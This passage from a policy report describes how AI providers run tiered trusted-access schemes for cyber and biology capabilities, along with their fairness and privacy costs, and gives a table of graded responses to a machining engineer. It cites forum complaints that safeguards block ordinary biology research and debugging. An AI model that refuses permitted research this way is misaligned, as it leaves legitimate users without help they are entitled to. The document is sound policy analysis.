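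Requiring a licence involves the government, which may know things about a foreign firm that the provider doesn't. A licence suits a named customer with a defined project, but officials can't approve every reply in a conversation. Refusing all access is appropriate for a customer who is working on a weapon or who keeps trying to defeat the safeguards. TIME reported in 2025 that Anthropic removes users who consistently try to defeat them. Closing an account after a single alarm is a poor response, since nearly all the accounts closed this way would belong to harmless people.

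### The trusted-access schemes of 2026

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with roughly 50 partners using Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose the partners, and WaveSpeed found no public sign-up or waiting list. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

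OpenAI gave many more people access from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a scheme in which users unlock more powerful abilities by passing stricter checks. OpenAI had trained the most permissive model it offered in May mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary one.

Anthropic has since moved closer to this approach. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security workers apply for one of three tiers. OpenAI now calls its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

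| Scheme | Who can apply | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business check, description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Evidence of real testing work, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems | Authority to test them, joint review with the US government, at most 25 users |
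| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | Review of identity, risk and intended use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Separate approval, and another for the GPT-6 Cyber model |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind for biology | Organizations with business contracts, and US university labs | Safety and compliance requirements, approved users only |

Approved users still face limits. Anthropic bans some activities in all three tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI's approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

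Both companies also try to stop access from spreading beyond the people they vetted. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models for a client, but only if the client receives finished work and never prompts the model. Vetted accounts are attractive to thieves, so Anthropic requires organizations in the two higher tiers to use logins that resist phishing. If an organization exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

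Access for biologists has come more slowly. In April, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI was first offering GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, only to US customers. By June, eligible organizations anywhere could apply (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). University labs have a separate plan, available only in the United States (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). In August, Anthropic was still enrolling the first participants in a scheme it was developing with the US government. Anthropic now takes applications through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

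### Fairness, privacy and foreign users

These schemes favour people who work for established organizations. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. A small security firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year, employs at least two testers with professional certificates, and shows evidence of recent work. A talented beginner in a country where few people can afford the certificates would struggle to meet those conditions.

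Researchers have complained as well. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user says that the company's tools block even ordinary debugging and that trusted access seems to be limited to the US or hard for individuals to get. Another thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, describes an overnight research task that stopped without warning before a deadline. Two forum posts can't show how common these problems are, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

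Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days, but that is not an independent appeal. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A provider could at least explain its decision and let someone outside the original review reconsider it.

The loss of privacy goes beyond a passport photograph and a selfie. Anthropic generally requires members of its cyber scheme to let it keep their data, so that it can look for misuse. Security firms' conversations may describe unfixed flaws in their own or their clients' systems, and a leak would help attackers exploit them. Anthropic is developing a system that stores the conversations on the customer's own infrastructure while automated monitoring continues. This seems a good compromise, though it is not yet generally available.

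Foreign users who wanted Specialized Access, such as a German company testing its power grid, would also have to accept a review involving the US government. Some allies might tolerate that, but many other countries wouldn't want a foreign government to learn how they test their critical systems. Identity checks would give a provider better records of nationality, which would let it keep serving Americans during another order like the one in June, but those records would also make it easier for a government to exclude foreigners.

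### What this means for the engineer

Today's filters would probably not flag the foreign engineer with the inaccurate machine tool. Machining isn't among the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers flagged, and the nuclear classifier is designed to detect conversations about weapons, which the engineer has no reason to start. The main trusted-access schemes are for security and biology. To control this kind of help, a provider would have to add precision machining to its filters and find a way to vet engineers.

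The table shows one reasonable set of responses if it did. "Verified" means the provider has confirmed the engineer's identity and job at the turbine-parts firm.

| Request | Unverified user | Verified engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An explanation of why machines lose accuracy as they warm up | Answer | Answer |
| A fix that appears in full in a public manual | Answer | Answer |
| New code that restores the machine's ordinary accuracy | Answer and log | Answer and log |
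| New code that brings the machine to a controlled level of accuracy | Refuse the code, explain the general method, and offer an identity check | Give trusted access after checking what the machine will cut, with an export licence if the law requires one |
| Ordinary questions that together cover most steps in making a centrifuge part | Pause help with those steps and have staff review the account | Pause help with those steps until the firm explains the project |
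| Any request, once the provider knows the parts are for uranium centrifuges | Close the account | Stop all help unless the government grants a licence |
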